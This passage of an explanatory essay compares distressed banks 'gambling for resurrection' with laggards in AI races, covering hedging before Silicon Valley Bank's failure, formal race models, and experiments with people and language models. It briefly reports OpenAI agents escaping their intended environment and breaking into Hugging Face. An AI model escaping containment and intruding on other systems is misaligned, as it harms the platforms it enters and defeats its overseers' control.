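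Bank managers often own few shares and may lose their jobs and reputations if the bank fails, so they tend to be more cautious than shareholders would like. But managers who are otherwise sure to lose their jobs may take a risk to keep them, as a leader facing removal might.

Supervisors may also force the bank to be cautious. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used differences in supervisory strictness during the 2008 financial crisis to estimate that stricter supervision reduced dividends. Some of the caution that Ben-David and colleagues observed may therefore have been compliance with supervisors. Their results were similar after excluding banks under formal restrictions for low capital, but this does not rule out informal pressure. Uninsured lenders can also refuse to deal with a bank that looks reckless.

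### Silicon Valley Bank and the hedges of 2022

The best recent evidence of gambling by banks concerns interest rates. When rates rose in 2022, the long-term bonds and loans that US banks held lost about $2.2 trillion in market value. Banks can offset such losses with hedges, which are contracts that gain value when rates rise. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) found in *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks* that some banks sold or reduced their hedges while rates were still rising.

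Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 but only 0.4% a year later. Selling the hedges let it report a profit but exposed it more to rising interest rates, so that a further rise of one percentage point would have reduced the value of its assets by roughly 5.6%, up from 3.7%. Its shareholders would have gained if rates had fallen, while the FDIC would have borne much of the loss if rates had risen enough to make the bank fail. Other banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits were also more likely to reduce their hedges.

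This fits the theory, but the banks may simply have wanted to report better earnings. It was not typical of banks either. Among the 98 publicly traded banks that reported on hedging, the average share of assets hedged rose from 5.4% to 6.5% during 2022. In the 2025 revision of *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024), which replaced the 2023 study, Granja, Jiang and colleagues are more cautious and "speculate" that some vulnerable banks gambled. They also show that banks moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into an accounting category that records them at cost instead of market value, and that weaker banks were more likely to do this. Relabeling a bond does not make it riskier, but it hides the loss and so makes it easier to put off raising capital.

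These findings do not directly contradict those of Ben-David and colleagues, because the two studies cover different banks and different risks. Jiang and colleagues mainly looked at banks whose depositors might flee, while Ben-David and colleagues looked at banks with little capital on paper and volatile earnings. A bank with large unrecorded losses on its bonds might not count as distressed by Ben-David and colleagues' measures. If it sold a profitable hedge, its reported equity could rise, which they would count as an improvement.

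The results in the earlier data also depend on how distress is measured. When Ben-David and colleagues defined it by the market value of publicly traded banks' equity, the increase in capital was no longer statistically significant. Results from other settings that they cite are also mixed. In Iceland, banks refinanced loans to their owners and other large borrowers after the market turmoil of August 2007, while US banks that lost money when oil prices fell in 2014 reduced their debt. The evidence suggests that gambling is a danger at some banks but is not what distressed banks usually do.

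### Closing weak banks early

One remedy is for regulators to close a bank before its owners have nothing left to lose. If they close the bank in the example when its assets are worth 102, the shareholders receive 2 and the insurer loses nothing. The shareholders would still prefer the gamble, which would pay them 10 on average, so early closure works by taking the decision away from them.

Congress adopted this approach after the savings and loan crisis, in the FDIC Improvement Act of 1991, which requires regulators to impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital falls. An undercapitalized bank may not pay dividends or take deposits through brokers, and it must have a plan to restore its capital. If it continues to weaken, regulators are supposed to close it while it still has some capital.

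The evidence on the 1991 rules is mixed. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks increased their equity ratios by over 50% more after the law passed than before. But new international capital standards arrived at about the same time, and the larger increases did not persist into 2005–2014.

There is better evidence on strict supervision in general. Correia and colleagues found that it led banks to recognize more losses, made closure faster and more likely, and reduced the FDIC's costs when banks failed. But it can also reduce lending, which may hurt borrowers who have done nothing wrong.

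Early closure also requires money and accurate accounts, and thrift regulators in the 1980s had neither. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts were insolvent measured by tangible capital, but only 71 were insolvent under the regulators' lenient accounting rules, which determined when regulators could act. The insurance fund could not afford to close even those 71. The 1991 law made regulators act sooner, but they still rely on reported capital, and the relabeling of bonds in 2021 and 2022 kept an estimated $175 billion of losses off banks' books.

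## Companies and states that are behind in an AI race

The first company to build a powerful new AI system may take most of the customers, money and influence. If so, finishing a month late is about as bad for a competitor as finishing a year late. The survival threshold is then the date the leader finishes, and a company that is behind and expects to miss it may gain by cutting safety work to go faster. Doing so gives it some chance of coming first, and if its system causes a disaster, people outside the company bear most of the harm.

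Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that even if one lab wants to develop AI responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", and that this pushes everyone to speed up. Writers on AI races rarely call this gambling for resurrection, though several use the same logic. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) comes closest to the phrase, describing a laggard that cuts corners to "gamble for advantage".

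Formal models of these races also include the front-runner's reaction, which the basic calculation leaves out. The front-runner knows that the laggard may rush, and may cut its own safety work in response.

### How the gap affects safety in the models

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016), presents a model that later work builds on. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

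Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the front-runner is ahead by Δ. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the front-runner's. Doing so is worth just under s − Δ to the laggard, where s is the front-runner's safety level, while letting the front-runner win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore holds back only if:

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

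The front-runner chooses the highest safety level that still wins, which is Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e. With e at 0.5, the results are:

| Gap in capability | Front-runner's safety level | Laggard's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The team that is behind is always less careful than the leader, but it never wins, so it never causes the disaster itself. The leader creates the danger because it has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead, and the danger is greatest when the teams are almost level.

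Weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and a team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75. This is closer to gambling for resurrection, because a weak team can guess that it is probably behind. More information makes this race more dangerous overall. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the chance of a disaster is 42% when both teams know everything, 33% when each knows only its own capability, and zero when neither knows any capability.

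Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that the more advanced competitor does not always win. In their version, each state has a net performance k, equal to its capability minus its safety level, and luck also matters:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m measures how decisive a performance lead is. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. If m is close to zero, the race is nearly a coin toss, and a state gains almost nothing by cutting corners. Races are therefore usually more dangerous when a lead is more decisive.

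Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's progress. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only in very decisive races, above about m = 6 in their main example, and that openness is safer than secrecy below that level. They also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This seems realistic for AI, since several companies run powerful systems at once.

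In Stafford and colleagues' model, unlike the previous two, a competitor can wait until it understands the technology better. Two rivals gain knowledge at random over time, and each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait. Losing the race reduces a rival's payoff by e, which is less than 1, and a disaster reduces both rivals' payoffs by 1.

A simplified example shows when a laggard would rush. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, and it counts the harm of losing as 0.8, on a scale where winning is 0 and a disaster is 1. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 60% chance of achieving nothing and losing later. The expected harm from deploying is 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, which is less than the 0.8 from waiting, so it deploys. If the harm of losing were only 0.2, the expected harm from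 deploying would be 0.22 and the laggard would wait. It would also wait if the harm of losing were 0.8 but its chance of winning were only 2%, with the same chance of disaster, because the expected harm from deploying would be just over 0.8.

A laggard is dangerous when it finds losing intolerable and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. In such a race, Stafford and colleagues find that the risk of disaster falls as the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a technology it understands better. While the laggard is behind, the front-runner may also take more risk to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A laggard that can tolerate losing or is hopelessly behind holds back, and the danger rises as it catches up.

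*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the industry's total resources stay the same, having more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it, but the firms race anyway.

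Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose that success is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and any firm's AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. Building AGI first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, but letting an equally careless rival build it first is worth −20. A firm in this position would rather that nobody built AGI, but it prefers winning to losing, whether or not it is behind.

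The models differ on what happens if a front-runner becomes more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a front-runner that raises safety above Δ/e gives the laggard a chance to overtake it, as Adler fears. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to slower, safer development, its competitors slow down too.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps. The unsafe choice also paid 1.4 units more, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round, and whoever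 was ahead at the end won 100 units.

The winner could then lose all its earnings in a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those facing 60%. A separate measure of participants' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later.

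The result in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Among people who had just played safe against a safe opponent, each step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant when the analysis controlled for each person's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly with each step ahead. The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor. For people who were level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just played unsafe.

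The design also makes the effect of position hard to interpret. Only winners and people who tied for first place could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units each round at no risk. This is an extreme case of a cut-off loss, but the loser in a real AI race would still be exposed to the consequences of its own unsafe system.

In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and versions of it for three to five players. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was first or tied for first. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and the model chose the unsafe option 50% of the time when last and 63% when first. Unsafe choices move a player ahead, so this reversal may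 only mean that reckless players tended to be in front. Position made little difference for a second model, GPT-5.4-nano.

These results are weak evidence about whether AI systems gamble when they are losing, because the models may not have been able to tell when they were behind. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model on the rules, it recalled them correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time.

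### How far the analogy holds

Limited liability caps what a bank's shareholders can lose, but nothing protects an AI company's owners from a catastrophe that harms everyone. In the example based on Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard rushes only if losing is more than a quarter as bad as a disaster. Few executives would think coming second in a market is that bad compared with a global catastrophe. The argument is therefore stronger for smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack on strangers, where the company's own loss is capped. It applies to a global catastrophe only if executives think that the chance of one is small, that a rival would cause one anyway, or that the rival's victory would itself be a catastrophe.

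A laggard can also gamble without being unsafe. It could put most of its researchers on an unusual design, for example, or bet the company on a single product. Either bet widens the range of possible results, but failure would mostly hurt investors and employees. The basic calculation predicts only that laggards will want more variance. The race models turn this into a prediction about safety by assuming that a competitor can gain speed only by giving up safety.

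An actor that comes second in an AI race may still keep a lot, which would leave it less to gain from a desperate attempt to win. An actor that is behind can copy the leader's methods, sell a cheaper product, specialize, merge with another company or campaign for a pause. *Against Racing to AGI* questions whether even a state that won the race could completely dominate the losers.

Front-runners also feel the pressure. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause because China would not pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". He was describing the same cut-off loss that is supposed to drive laggards, but he was speaking for a country that believes it is ahead.

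### What AI companies have done

There is little good evidence on whether AI companies become less careful as they fall behind. A comparison of their written policies on when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release fits the idea. *Have we already lost?*, an essay on an AI safety forum, judges Anthropic's policy the strictest, followed by Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's, and calls many of the others much weaker. These three companies are also among the front-runners. But their policies may be stricter because they can afford more safety staff, or because their founders and employees worried more about safety from the start.

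A strict policy is also worth less if the company changes it under pressure. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the campaign website If Anyone Builds It, accuses Anthropic of changing its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that companies that used to prohibit military work now accept it. Its examples of companies working with the military include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the change is not limited to companies that are behind.

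The same article shows why it is hard to rank companies by safety. The French company Mistral complained that the report behind the article penalized it for publishing its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Mistral argued that publishing them lets customers build in the safety controls they need. Whether or not the practice is safe, smaller companies often use it to compete. A poor safety score could therefore reflect a company's business model rather than a last attempt to win the race.

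In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI, a front-runner, escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was one of the most serious of the year, and it shows that being near the front of the race does not guarantee safety. It does not prove that front-runners are less careful, since a more capable system can do more damage with the same precautions.

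OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models, even though it had close rivals. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Critics doubt that such statements are complete. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The company may have wanted to slow down while resisting rules that would have required it to.

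A proper test would follow one company over time to see whether it cut safety work after falling behind, and none of this evidence does that. Distressed banks on average reduce risk, which is a reason not to assume that AI companies cut safety work when they fall behind.

### Rushed deployment and preventive attack by states

A state that is behind could rush its own system into use or try to stop its rival through sabotage or a military attack. Either would be dangerous, but an attack can be explained without gambling for resurrection. If a rival's new technology will shift the balance of power, a state may prefer to fight now, while it is still strong, rather than face a stronger rival later. Political scientists call this preventive war. A state with that motive may be in no immediate danger of failing, and may even be ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish the two dangers and model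 only the risks of developing and using the technology.

The distinction is less clear for deployment, because fear of a rival could make the front-runner rush as much as the laggard. Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment even though both acknowledge that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* suggests that each government knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid that the other will get it first.

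In one historical parallel, the US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of a state taking risks because it believed it was behind. It is useful evidence that the belief matters more than the facts, but a state can build more missiles without building them less safely.

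The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues found this very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb. That fear can explain why the United States started the project and worked so fast, but not the test itself, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

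### Making it less costly to lose

If laggards take risks because losing would be so bad for them, one remedy is to let them keep more when they lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the front-runner's safety level is Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so halving enmity doubles safety. With a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the chance of a disaster from 60% to 20%. To reduce enmity, they suggest building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

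A promise to share the prize after winning is hard to believe, because the winner will no longer need the loser's cooperation. Voters who want to promise mercy to a leader for ending a losing war face the same problem. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the front-runner shares other discoveries in return. They argue that both sides can have enough self-interest in such a pact to keep to it without outside enforcement. But when the rewards of winning are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

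If the front-runner shares knowledge that helps the laggard catch up, the race becomes more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, though in Stafford and colleagues' model this can make a bitter race safer. Safety research can also make a disaster more likely overall. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where enmity is low, both sides hold back from the most powerful version available to them if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but deploy it immediately if the chance is below about 17%. Research that reduced the danger from 25% to 15% could therefore increase the overall risk by leading both sides to deploy a version they would otherwise have held back.

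Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers between competitors can make the race safer. A publicly funded project that puts safety before speed can also help, because private firms respond by becoming more cautious. Extra resources reduce the risk when there are few firms, since each can do more safety work, but increase it when there are many. A government that subsidizes laggards so that they can afford to be careful might therefore make the race faster and more dangerous.
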